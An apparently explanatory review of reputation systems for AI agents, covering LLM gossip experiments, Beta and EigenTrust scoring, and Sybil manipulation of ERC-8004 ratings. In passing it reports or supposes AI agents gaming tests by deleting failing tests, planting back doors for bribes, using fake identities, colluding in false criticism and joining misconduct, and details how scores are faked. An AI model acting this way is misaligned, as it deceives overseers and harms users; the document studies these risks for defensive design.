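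*Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) tests the range between private and public opinion with agents that learn by trial and error. In one game, Harvest, they collect apples that grow back more slowly as fewer remain, and they can temporarily knock each other out of play with a beam. Each agent forms opinions of the others from what it sees, then either keeps them private or averages them with those of agents within a set distance or of the whole population. How far opinions spread affects how much the agents cooperate, and in Harvest, sharing them makes the agents more peaceful and less likely to exhaust the apples. However, Wu fixes in advance which acts count as good or bad and builds each agent's reputation into the reward it learns from, so the result can't show whether ordinary agents would judge each other soundly or mind being judged.

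A code might also steer its judges by explaining what their ratings are for. Pires and colleagues tested four added instructions on four models. In one, they told the model that its opinion could affect whether people help each other in future, and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. This pushed the models towards image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of refusing a bad recipient fell from 70% to 44%. The models apparently took the goal to mean rewarding all helping and punishing all refusals, which is a poor way to achieve it when reputations are public. In another instruction, the researchers asked what would happen to cooperation if everyone judged as the model did. Llama 3.1 8B then condemned almost everybody, and its approval of donors who helped a good recipient fell from 85% to 2%.

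None of the four instructions stated a norm outright, such as "refusing to deal with a known cheat is not an offence". Whoever drafts a code for AI agents could include that sentence, which would be more direct than hoping that each model infers a good norm from the code's purpose.

### Agents that keep track of each other

In other experiments, language models play the games themselves instead of judging scenarios, so they can lose points by helping or by trusting the wrong partner. An early example is *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024). Each agent started with 10 units. A donor could give up any amount, and the recipient received double. Donors could see information about the recipient's reputation. The best-performing half of the agents survived into the next generation, and later generations inherited strategies from earlier ones. The agents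 knew that the game had a final round, so purely self-interested players had no stable reason to give. Zhu and colleagues object to the known final round and to the agents' central access to information about others' dealings, which a decentralised network might not offer.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, let the agents write the reputations themselves. ("MASs" are multi-agent systems.) Their system, RepuNet, works as follows:

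1. After each encounter, an agent describes its partner's reputation in a sentence or two and adds a score from −1 to 1. It also updates its view of its own reputation.
2. It decides whether to stay connected to that partner for future encounters.
3. If the encounter left it pleased or annoyed, it may gossip about the partner to a third agent.
4. The listener rates how credible the gossip is, partly from the gossiper's own reputation, and revises its opinion of the agent in question.

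The main experiments used 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, which played three games five times each. The first was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In the second game, residents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme that was inconvenient for them but good for the community. In the third, investors gave money to a trustee who had promised to share the proceeds but could break that promise.

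In the last five rounds, agents with RepuNet cooperated at rates of 93%, 85% and 98% in the three games, compared with 9%, 19% and 17% for agents without it. Agents that could gossip but kept no reputations cooperated at rates of 46%, 29% and 26%. Agents that kept reputations but could not gossip did almost as well as those with the full system, at 90%, 81% and 96%. Cooperative agents formed dense clusters and punished those with poor reputations by excluding them, cutting their links to them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, RepuNet made a similar difference with Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

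Zhu and colleagues criticise this experiment for starting with altruists. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompts described ten of the agents as altruistic and cooperative and the other ten as self-interested. The objection is reasonable, because the altruists gave the group a core of good partners from the first round, but the altruists can't account for the whole result. The group without RepuNet contained the same altruists and cooperated only 9% of the time, so most of them had stopped cooperating too. With RepuNet, the overall rate was 93%. If everyone played equally often, the self-interested agents must have cooperated about 86% of the time, even if every altruist always cooperated.

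About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, and the agents that others talked about most had the best reputations. Ren and colleagues contrast this with human gossip. The agents' gossip may have been so positive partly because 85% of them were taking part by the end, so there was more good conduct to report. Still, agents that prefer to praise could be slow to pass on a warning.

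### Gossip among self-interested agents

Zhu and colleagues tell every agent in their system, ALIGN, that it is rational, far-sighted and interested only in its own points. Nine agents play 36 rounds of the donation game, in which a donor can give up 1 point so that the recipient gains 5, and no pair meets twice. Only the two players see what the donor did. The recipient then posts a public message about it in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and future donors can read the log of all messages.

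The table gives the share of rounds in which donors helped, averaged over five runs. In the first two columns, the prompt described the game as endless, although it stopped after 36 rounds. In the last column, the agents knew when the game would end.

| Model | Endless, no gossip | Endless, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
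| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |

The last four, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, follow the theory closely. They refuse to help when nobody will hear about it, help when word will spread, and refuse again when they can foresee the end of the game. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner either always helped or never helped, depending on what it was told about the game's length. GPT-4o mini helps almost regardless of the end date, which suggests habit more than an understanding of reputation. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes reasoned that no reward or retaliation could follow because it would not meet the same partner again, overlooking the effect of gossip on everyone else.

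This is better evidence for peer enforcement than RepuNet provides, because selfish agents created the sanctions themselves. The sanctions also worked against some kinds of bad behaviour. When one agent always refused to help and posted nothing, the others helped it less and less as reports accumulated. In another test, two agents refused to help anyone, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more points than the colluders, because they compared the public messages with their own experience.

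The theory behind ALIGN has a gap that shows why rules for judging conduct matter. In the proof that gossip can sustain cooperation, donors help anyone who has never been reported for refusing, and recipients truthfully report what the donor did. If a donor with a clean record meets a known cheat, it should refuse under this strategy, but the cheat then truthfully reports the refusal, and everyone shuns the donor from then on. The donor would do much better to help the cheat. With the experiment's numbers and its γ of 0.99, keeping a clean record is worth almost 200 points, while carrying out the punishment is worth nothing. The threat of punishment is therefore not credible. Ending all cooperation after a single reported refusal would not solve this, because any recipient that was refused would then do better to claim that the donor had helped. A rule that excuses refusals to known cheats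 removes the conflict, since the donor can refuse and keep its good name.

Free-form messages can carry that kind of excuse, which may be one reason they worked better than simple signals. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had been told that 1 was positive. Even with that explanation, several models did worse than they had with free-form messages.

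Many reports were also milder than the conduct deserved. In the donation game, reasoning models mostly criticised refusals, while chat models mostly described them neutrally. In a related game where both players choose at the same time, 42.6% of the reasoning models' reports on defection were negative in tone, compared with 38.2% of the chat models'. A careful reader can still take warning from a neutral report, but has to decide whether the act was an offence.

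### Vague rules, rare breaches and silent witnesses

The experiments make it plausible that AI agents will sanction bad partners in a simple repeated game, where every act has a clear label and a witness who reports it. Acts covered by real codes of conduct rarely have either. In the donation game, "defect" is one of two permitted moves, so nobody has to work out whether an agent defected. When a coding agent removes a failing test, the change to the code can be identical whether the agent is hiding a fault or tidying up. Models already disagree about two-sentence scenarios, and words like "reasonable", "harmful" or "authorised" would add to that disagreement. Worked examples could reduce it, but agents will do some things that no list of examples covers.

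The games also involve frequent, small offences. Each agent in ALIGN acts as donor four times, and a habitual cheat reveals itself at once. But an agent that commits a serious breach once in 1,000 actions has a 0.4% chance of doing so in four observed actions and about a 10% chance in 100 actions. The usual sanction, refusing future help, may also be far too small for a serious breach.

The way agents combine opinions can also dilute the one report that matters. In Wu's framework, agents that exchange opinions take a plain average, and an agent with no evidence starts at zero. If one of five neighbours holds the lowest possible opinion of an offender, −1, and the other four have no evidence, all five end up at −0.2. Agents classify each observation only as good, bad or neither, so a petty offence lowers an agent's opinion of the offender as much as a catastrophic one.

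The hardest part of the premise is that witnesses will speak up. ALIGN's prompts require every recipient to publish a message, and publishing doesn't reduce the recipient's points. In the proof, a recipient's own points don't depend on what it reports, so it has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. If it lost even a hundredth of a point by reporting, a selfish recipient would do better to stay silent. It will never meet that donor again, so the warning only benefits others, which makes reporting a donation game of its own.

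Outside the laboratory, agents have reasons not to report misconduct. Checking a suspicious change takes time and computing power, and the accused may retaliate. A witness may also benefit from the breach. For example, the second agent on the coding project might get more work or better ratings if the first one's changes go through quickly. Some real agents have joined in misconduct that they could have reported.

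A community could treat silence about a breach as an offence, but peers would then need to know who had witnessed it. That is easy if a log records every reviewer and very difficult on an open network. The company that runs the repository could more simply require a verdict after every review, as ALIGN does. Reporting a fault then takes little extra effort, because the reviewer has already read the change. But a reviewer that gains from the breach can still meet the requirement by giving the change a good rating.

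## How peer reports become a reputation score, and how scores are faked

A gatekeeper has to combine witnesses' reports into a number it can compare with a threshold. A common method, the Beta score, adds one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad report to an agent's record, then divides the number of good reports by the total. If the coding agent has 18 good reports and 2 bad ones, its score is 19/22, or about 0.86. An agent with a single good report gets 2/3, and one with no reports gets 1/2.

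The imaginary reports keep a short record from looking perfect. Without them, the agent with one good report would score 100%, above the coding agent's 90%. The method is named after the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible rate of good conduct is, given the reports so far. The curve narrows as reports accumulate. Its standard deviation, a measure of its width, is about 0.24 for the agent with one report and 0.07 for the coding agent. A cautious gatekeeper could therefore look at the width as well as the score.

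The score also depends on what counts as a good report. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) applies the method to a knowledge base that AI agents write and review together. An agent earns a good report when the community accepts its contribution, or when its vote on another agent's contribution matches the final decision. It earns a bad one for a rejected contribution, a vote on the losing side, or a sanction. This rule works even when the truth is unknown, because there is always a final decision, but it rewards agreement. If four reviewers approve a change and the fifth correctly spots a back door, the fifth reviewer's score falls. Johnson also warns that agents running on the same language model make correlated judgements, so if the four share a model, their approvals may be little more evidence than a single approval.

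Old reports are less informative about an agent than recent ones, so Johnson gives them less weight. For an idle agent, the formula multiplies both counts by e^(−δt), where t is the number of rounds since the agent was last active and δ is the decay rate, 0.01 in Johnson's simulation. After 100 idle rounds, each count is about 37% of its former size. The coding agent's score stays at 0.86 because both counts shrink by the same proportion, but the next report affects it more. One bad report would lower the score to 0.77 after the break, compared with 0.83 if the agent had stayed active.

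As written, Johnson's formula makes the imaginary reports fade too, which creates a loophole. An agent with ten good and ten bad reports scores 0.5. After 500 idle rounds, its good and bad counts have each faded to about 0.07, so a single good report lifts its score to 0.94, well above the coding agent's. If only the real reports faded, its score would rise to 0.66.

### Weighting the raters

The Beta score gives every report the same weight. EigenTrust, an algorithm that Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to raters that others trust. The definition looks circular, since an agent's trust depends on its raters' trust, which depends on their raters' trust in turn. The algorithm gets around this by starting with a guess and correcting it repeatedly. Johnson's version works as follows:

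1. Add up each agent's assessments of every other agent, and count negative totals as zero. Convert the totals into shares, so that each agent's shares sum to 1.
2. Give each agent an amount of trust to start with, such as an equal part of the whole.
3. Let each agent pass its trust to the others according to its shares.
4. Reduce all the results by a fixed percentage, and give that amount to "seed" agents that an administrator has endorsed.
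5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Take three agents, A, B and C, with A as the only seed and a reduction of 10%. A's assessments give 3/4 of its trust to B and 1/4 to C. B has praised only A, and C has praised only B. If each starts with 1/3, the first iteration gives:

- A: 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.4
- B: 0.9 × (3/4 × 1/3 + 1/3) = 0.525
- C: 0.9 × (1/4 × 1/3) = 0.075

C's praise supplied 0.3 of B's total. But C now has only 0.075 to pass on, so in the second iteration the same praise adds less than 0.07, and B drops to about 0.34. The scores settle at about 0.476 for A, 0.417 for B and 0.107 for C.

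Suppose 1,000 fake accounts now join and praise only each other. No honest agent passes trust to them, and the 10% goes to A, so the ring's trust shrinks by a tenth with every iteration and approaches zero. But in Johnson's version, an agent that hasn't assessed anyone favourably spreads its trust evenly over the whole population. If B had praised nobody, nearly all of its trust would go to the fakes. Sending that trust to the seeds instead would prevent this.

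Johnson combines the two methods in a voting weight, γ × (Beta score) + (1 − γ) × (EigenTrust score), where γ is between 0 and 1. Beta scores run from 0 to 1, but EigenTrust scores sum to 1 across the population, so with 100 agents the average is 0.01. If γ is 0.5, an honest agent with a Beta score of 0.86 and an average EigenTrust score has a weight of 0.435. A member of a fake ring with the same Beta score and an EigenTrust score of 0 has a weight of 0.43. Unless the designer rescales the EigenTrust scores, the method that detects the ring has almost no effect on the vote.

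Johnson tested the protocol in a simulation with 100 agents of seven behavioural types. With a moderate number of bad participants, its precision (the share of accepted contributions that deserved acceptance) was 0.826, compared with 0.791 for a simple majority vote. In a harsher scenario it was 0.807, compared with 0.740. Weighting votes by reputation accounted for 3.2 percentage points in the first scenario and 6.9 in the second. The much simpler rule that reviewers must commit to their votes before seeing anyone else's contributed more, between 8.2 and 8.6 points. The simulation did not test the graduated sanctions, and Johnson leaves a full analysis of deliberate attacks to later work.

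### From scores to permissions

A score becomes a reputation gate when it unlocks something. Johnson sorts agents into tiers by their Beta score and their number of interactions:

- Tier 0 is for newcomers with too few interactions. They have the minimum voting weight and can't review or dispute anything. Their contributions go into a sandbox, a separate queue for low-stakes topics with extra scrutiny.
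- Tier 1 requires enough interactions and a fairly good score. Its members can review contributions.
- Tier 2 requires a higher score. Its members can also dispute accepted contributions and sit on the panels that settle disputes.

Advancing requires both a minimum score and a minimum count. With only a score threshold of 0.8, an agent could advance after three good reports, which would give it a score of 4/5. The threshold is still needed because any agent that stayed long enough would reach the minimum count.

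When thresholds are strict, a mistaken or malicious complaint does most harm to newcomers, because they have the fewest other reports to offset it. If Tier 2 required a score of 0.95, an agent with a spotless record would reach it after 18 good reports, but an agent with one bad report would need 37 good reports. For an agent with 199 good reports, one bad report lowers the score only from 0.995 to 0.990.

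Newcomers score 0.5, and gatekeepers that require a higher score won't give them the work they need to raise it. If gatekeepers relax the rule, they also let in fake accounts and agents that have dropped a bad name and returned under a new one. Chishti and colleagues suggest asking newcomers for larger deposits, restricting them to sandboxed tasks, or letting them prove themselves on demonstration tasks, and they leave the best balance to future experiments. Sandboxing works better with people than with software, because a person has limited time to build a second account's record through weeks of minor contributions, while one operator can put 200 agents through the same process at once.

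### Separate scores for separate kinds of work

A single score also hides what an agent is good at. Chishti and colleagues give the example of choosing an agent to audit the security of a contract that handles $10 million. One candidate has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, which automated tests confirmed. A newer agent has completed only 50 debugging tasks, with an 88% success rate, but it has also done 30 security audits, and human experts judged 85% of them successful. A single score favours the first agent, although success at debugging is weak evidence of skill at auditing.

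The AgentReputation framework keeps a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work, so the 500 debugging tasks don't count towards the audit. The cards also give more weight to stronger checks. Expert review counts more than automated tests, which count more than static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it. Even if the first agent had ten security tasks that only automated scanners had checked, the newer agent would still win. The framework could then reject the first agent or require a larger deposit from it.

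Chishti and colleagues do not specify how many passed tests equal one expert review in the ranking, and they call this an open problem. The number could decide who gets the job. If a review counts as two tests, an agent can make up for missing reviews with a few days of easy work. If it counts as 200, hardly anything except reviews matters. Their proposal is a concept they have not tested.

*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) applies the same idea to trust that passes from agent to agent. In the simpler version, each agent has one score per field, such as medicine or law, and the algorithm calculates each field's scores in a way similar to EigenTrust. In the other version, a language model converts the text of each interaction into 384 numbers that represent its topic, and the topic determines how much of the sender's reputation passes on. If a respected medical agent hires another agent to write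 code, little of its medical reputation passes to that agent.

Seliuchenko, who works for the vendor robutler.ai, tested this on a network of 50 agents in eight fields. Without an attack, 78% of the top five results for ten search queries came from the right field. That share didn't change when two finance agents boosted each other and sent 82 spam calls to well-connected agents, most of them in other fields. It fell to 74% when two medical agents boosted each other and spammed targets in medicine, where the algorithm couldn't distinguish their interactions from genuine ones.

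These results are weaker evidence of resistance to faking than they seem. The test had ten queries with five results each, so a drop of four percentage points means only two fewer correct results. More importantly, the measure checks only an agent's field, so a fake finance agent in the top five for a finance query counts as correct. This may be why the figure rose to 80% when five finance agents praised each other in a ring. Seliuchenko also reports that malicious agents ranked in the bottom 30%, which is better evidence of resistance, though the network was small and had few attackers.

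Separate scores make the newcomer problem worse, because every agent is a newcomer in each field it hasn't worked in. When the coding agent asks to rewrite its own instructions, it may have a long record in program repair but has none in that kind of work.

### Fake raters and hostile ones

In a Sybil attack, one party runs many false identities to distort a reputation system. An agent with two good reports and eight bad ones has a Beta score of 3/12, or 0.25. If its owner creates 50 accounts and each posts one good report, the score rises to 53/62, or about 0.85, almost the same as the honest coding agent's. Agents may also try this themselves. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on an agent that had used fake identities.

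Two agents with real customers can raise their scores without fake accounts by agreeing to rate each other highly. If honest agents trust either of them, EigenTrust passes some of that trust to the other. Limiting how much one rater can add to one agent's score helps against a pair, but a larger group can get around the limit by spreading its praise among more members.

EigenTrust limits the damage from malicious bad ratings by counting negative totals as zero. A hostile rater can withhold its own trust from a competitor but can't cancel the trust that others give. However, a truthful warning has no more effect than a false one. If one customer discovers that an agent steals passwords and 20 satisfied customers haven't noticed, the agent keeps nearly all of its trust.

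Seliuchenko adds an optional negative rating to give warnings more force. Its effect depends on the severity of the accusation and the reputation of the accuser, and an accusation backed by a cryptographic signature on the agent's response counts six times as much as one without. In the benchmark, accusations with a severity of 0.95 cut the reputation of two malicious agents by 60% to 66% without changing the ranks of legitimate agents. All those accusations were true, but a false one from a reputable competitor could do the same damage. A signature proves only what the agent answered, not that the answer was harmful.

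### What happened on ERC-8004

ERC-8004, the proposed blockchain standard for agents, lets anyone register an agent and almost anyone rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the registry's launch (29 January on Ethereum and a few days later on the other two) to 13 May 2026. By then there were 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. Most of the registrations were placeholders. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

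The registry rejects ratings from an agent's owner and from operators the owner has authorised. Any other account can rate the agent without paying a deposit or proving that it ever used the agent. Each rating is a number with up to two labels that the rater invents. Readers select which raters to include, and the registry gives them an unweighted average. Its designers warn that an average over all raters is open to Sybil attacks, and they expected outside services to filter and weight the ratings. This would require a reputation system for raters, which Xiong and colleagues found did not yet exist.

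The averages often make no sense even when nobody cheats. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of these were revenue figures. On Ethereum, some raters used the label "review" for a score out of 5 and others for a score out of 100.

One rater can also set the average to almost any value, because the registry accepts ratings from −10^38 to 10^38. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating of (n + 1)τ − nm moves the average to τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

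A cap of 100 would stop such extreme ratings, but the attacker could still raise an agent's average by posting ratings of 100. An agent with n ratings that average m needs n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) of these, rounded up, to reach a threshold of τ. For example, an agent with four ratings that average 85 needs two more of 100 to reach 90. For the median agent on each chain, one such rating was enough. Posting it cost $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Among the agents on Base with payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of the attack.

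To find Sybil reviewers, they traced each reviewer's account back to its first funder, that funder's first funder, and so on, and grouped reviewers with a common origin. An account needs some of the chain's own currency to pay the fee for posting a rating, so somebody has to fund it. They also linked accounts across chains, so if one address was the first to fund a reviewer on Ethereum and another on Base, both went in the same group. They ignored smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as funders, because many unrelated people may use the same one.

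| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid rating after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

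Reviewers can share a funder without committing fraud. Two strangers who withdraw their first coins from the same exchange may appear to have a common origin, and so may customers of a company that sets up their accounts. Xiong and colleagues give no false-positive rate, so the percentages are better read as the share of reviewers who might belong to coordinated groups.

The evidence against some groups is stronger. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder financed 20 reviewers that wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings on that chain. Almost three quarters of these ratings were exactly 70, and 6,295 arrived within 24 hours. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction. The main test ignores smart contracts as funders and could have missed this group,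 so the method may also undercount.

The purpose of the flagged ratings is less clear. On Ethereum, they raised scores by a median of 11 points among agents that also had other ratings, and by 15.9 points among those with a working service, as one would expect from sellers who want customers. On BNB Smart Chain, they lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points, and on Base they made almost no difference. Much of the activity there looks like automated filler that covers as many agents as possible. The study shows that on two of the three chains, discarding suspicious ratings would leave a gatekeeper with no ratings for most of the rated agents, but it doesn't establish that anyone lost money by relying on a manipulated score.

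### Repairs, and what they cost honest newcomers

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard, three of which would put little burden on newcomers. The registry could use a single test to distinguish live agents from reserved names. It could define the unit, range and direction of each label, with one standard label for an overall rating. Finally, it could replace the plain average with a median or trimmed mean, limit each reviewer's contribution (one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times), and give more weight to agents with many separate reviewers who can show evidence.

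A median resists a few extreme ratings, because an attacker has to control about half of all ratings to move it freely. But flagged reviewers wrote more than 90% of the ratings on BNB Smart Chain and Base, and if most of those ratings are fake, they determine the median.

The other three recommendations make influence harder to get. Each rating would have to refer to a payment or task that others can verify. Changing a score would cost more when more money depends on it, for example by requiring a deposit that the rater loses if someone successfully disputes the rating. A default filter would group reviewers by their source of funds or by a confirmed identity and cap each group's influence. The ban on rating one's own agent would then cover every account in the owner's group. Xiong and colleagues have not built or tested these recommendations. A patient attacker could evade the funding filter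 by drawing money from several sources, and honest newcomers who got their first coins from the same popular service would have to share one cap.

Proof of payment is the most intuitive fix, since a customer who paid for a service has probably used it. The standard already has an optional field for it, but does not check what reviewers enter. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each chain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents use to buy services, even though a payment to anyone counted.

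The few ratings on Base that came with proof of payment were no less suspicious than the rest, since 92.6% of them came from flagged reviewers. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a self-declared proof doesn't show whether a rating is genuine. However, of the 770 ratings with proof, 669 included a payment code that leads to an actual transfer, and all but one of those transfers went through the same escrow service, which holds a customer's money until the job is done. The reviewers may therefore have been customers of one platform that had also funded their accounts, in which case the funding test would have flagged real buyers. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

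An agent's owner can stage even a verified payment by buying the agent's services through a second account, leaving a glowing review and getting the money back minus fees. Seliuchenko gives paid interactions three times the normal weight and cuts the weight of interactions with hidden content to 0.3, so an attacker needs about ten hidden interactions to match one real sale, which is easy for software. Honest newcomers would need a paying customer before a rating counted for much. An agent that works for free on open-source projects might never have one, and ratings from maintainers who read every line of its code would count for less than a rating from a stranger who had paid it a cent.

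Independent validation avoids relying on customers, and ERC-8004's verification registry is meant to support it. Validators might repeat the work with a deposit at stake, verify a mathematical proof that the agent ran the right program, or rely on secure hardware to confirm it. Xiong and colleagues found no working version of this registry on any of the three chains. Validators can also approve bad work in exchange for a favour, so Chishti and colleagues propose assigning them at random, having others cross-check their results, and tracking how reliable each one is. The checks also cost money. An established agent can spread the cost of an expert review over many jobs, but a newcomer has to pay before it has any income, or settle for a cheap scan that adds little to its reputation.

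*AgentValve* assumes that fake accounts will exist and limits what they can gain. Agents extend limited amounts of credit to each other. To pay a provider, a buyer has to find one or more chains of credit that lead from itself to the provider and together have enough unused credit to cover the payment. A contract on the blockchain reserves that credit until the buyer gives feedback. Good feedback releases the credit, and the buyer also extends new credit, equal to the payment, directly to the provider. Neutral feedback or silence only releases the reserved credit, and bad feedback destroys it.

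Suppose honest agents have extended $20 of credit to accounts that belong to a swindler. The swindler can add 10,000 accounts and have them extend $1,000 of credit to each other, but every payment from an honest buyer still has to pass through the original $20. Simulations with 10,000 added identities tested two simple policies, one that counted positive ratings and one that added up the reported value of transactions. Both authorised 10,000 times as much money as they would have for one identity, while the total under AgentValve didn't change.

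The limit applies at any one moment, so total losses can exceed it over time. A swindler can earn more credit by delivering good service for a while. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline for feedback, the credit becomes available again and the swindler can repeat the fraud. Hostile buyers can also destroy credit between honest agents by paying for services and then complaining. The design caps this damage by limiting the length of each chain. With at most ten links, each dollar that attackers pay to honest agents can destroy at most nine dollars of credit.

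Much of the burden of this protection falls on newcomers. A new provider can get its first credit by paying a non-refundable fee of the same amount, so to accept payments of $20 it must first pay $20. A new buyer can make a first payment without credit of its own, but only to a provider that already has enough credit from one of the system's founding agents. Those agents are assumed to be honest, so someone has to choose them well, as with the seeds in EigenTrust.

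Credit is also scarce in a young market. The designers built a 1,055-account network from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026 and tried to route 100 payments through it. Forty-four were impossible because no combination of chains had enough credit, and only 50 went through even with generous limits on the number and length of chains. In a simulated market of 8,192 agents that each extended credit to six others, all the sampled payments succeeded under the same limits. The shortage should therefore ease as a market grows, but it would be worst for early entrants.

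This approach works for purchases because a buyer's possible loss is known in advance. For the coding agent, the maintainers would have to estimate the possible loss from one unreviewed merge before they could reserve credit for it, and a back door in widely used software could cause a loss larger than any amount they had reserved.

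## When the loss of reputation deters misconduct

Suppose the coding agent's score is accurate. Its principal earns $1,000 a month from the agent's work while the agent's reputation is good, and would earn $200 if it were bad. Someone then offers to pay for a back door in the project. The principal does better by refusing if the present value of the future earnings it would lose exceeds the payment.

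Let β be what a dollar next month is worth today. If a bad reputation costs the agent $800 a month forever, the breach costs β × $800/(1 − β), or $79,200 if β is 0.99. If peers catch only one breach in ten, the expected cost falls to $7,920, and a bribe of $10,000 is worth taking. If the agent can rebuild its reputation in three months, the cost is about $2,350, even if peers are certain to catch the breach. How long a bad reputation lasts therefore matters as much as its monthly cost.

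The quickest way to escape a bad reputation is whitewashing, which means dropping the identity with the bad record and returning under a new one.

### What free identities cost newcomers

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) study whitewashing with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, neither gets anything. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. After each round, a fixed share of the players leaves for good and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but any player can take a new name for free.

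If names were permanent, one rule would deter defection: cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the last round. If new names are free, a player can defect, collect the extra point and return as a newcomer. The group could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single defection, which would deter any rational player, but then one player who defected out of malice or pressed the wrong key would end cooperation for everyone.

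A more robust solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Established players sometimes defect against a newcomer, who has to cooperate anyway. This makes a new name worth less than an old one with a clean record. Suppose 10% of players leave after each round, and established players defect against newcomers with probability q. A cheat who starts the next round as a newcomer then earns 1.9q fewer points on average than an established player, and has a 90% chance of staying for that round. The expected loss equals the 1 point gained by cheating when 0.9 × 1.9q = 1, so established players have to defect against newcomers about 58% of the time.

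This treatment is unfair to honest newcomers, and it wastes points because the newcomer loses more than the other player gains. The average player loses about half a point of the 10 it would earn over a lifetime of full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where mistakes occasionally happen, no equilibrium does significantly better. The loss is small because a single defection gains only 1 point. Dues have to rise with the gain from defection, and honest newcomers will stay away if the dues exceed what they expect to earn afterwards.

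Dues take many forms. When strangers traded Magic cards on the internet, the one without a reputation had to send a card first and hope that the other would reciprocate. An AI agent might have to accept low fees or pay for extra checks. Graduated authority, where an agent starts with small jobs, also treats newcomers worse than established agents. Friedman and Resnick consider such slow starts less efficient than direct dues, since small jobs waste opportunities while dues at least transfer value to someone. But small jobs also limit the damage a new AI agent can do, an important benefit that their model leaves out. A newcomer that has only paid dues can do as much damage as an established agent.

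An entry fee would replace dues with a direct payment, but it works badly when some players are much richer than others. In one of their examples, a rich player minds losing a dollar only a hundredth as much as a poor one. A fee high enough to stop rich players from defecting and buying a new name would cost a poor player the equivalent of more than 100 points. A poor player expects to earn at most 10 points in its lifetime, so it won't join. The principals of AI agents range from hobbyists to some of the world's largest companies, so the same fee could exclude the hobbyists without deterring the companies.

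Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary gives each person at most one such name per community, without learning which name it is. In their analogy for the cryptography, the applicant seals a new name in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before, then signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the page inside. People can still use ordinary names, but others have no reason to trust those names. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to give the identifier to the principal, because anyone can start another copy of the same software. The scheme would then depend on the intermediary's ability to spot two companies with the same owner.

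### Reputation as something to steal

*Tempting the Agent* adds the complication that clients entrust more to an agent with a better reputation, so it has more to steal. The model measures reputation by its level, which is how good the agent's ratings are, and its maturity, which is how much evidence supports them. Both run from 0 to 1 and together determine v, the volume of business that clients entrust to the agent. In the simulations, v is the square root of level and maturity multiplied together. An agent with a level of 0.9 gets a volume of 0.9 if its maturity is also 0.9, but only 0.3 if its maturity is 0.1.

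An honest agent earns a fee, f, on each unit of volume and pays for the effort it puts into its work. An agent that betrays its clients takes a share, θ, of the volume, then pays a restart cost to get back into business under a new identity or a damaged one. If the market requires a stake, a deposit proportional to volume, the agent also loses that as a penalty, which is known as slashing.

In a single round with θ = 0.5, f = 0.05, a restart cost of 0.1, no stake and no cost of effort, betrayal brings 0.45v − 0.1 more than honesty. Betraying its clients leaves an agent 0.055 worse off at a volume of 0.1 and 0.35 better off at a volume of 1. The break-even volume is about 0.22, so in this example an agent with few clients is safer to deal with than a market leader.

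This comparison leaves out the future fees that reputation is supposed to protect. If the agent stays honest forever and its volume stays the same, its fees are worth f/(1 − β) per unit of volume. *Tempting the Agent* shows that when reputations change very slowly and there is no stake, each improvement in reputation makes betrayal more tempting if θ is larger than this figure, and makes the agent more reliable if θ is smaller. With θ = 0.5 and f = 0.05, θ equals f/(1 − β) when β is 0.9.

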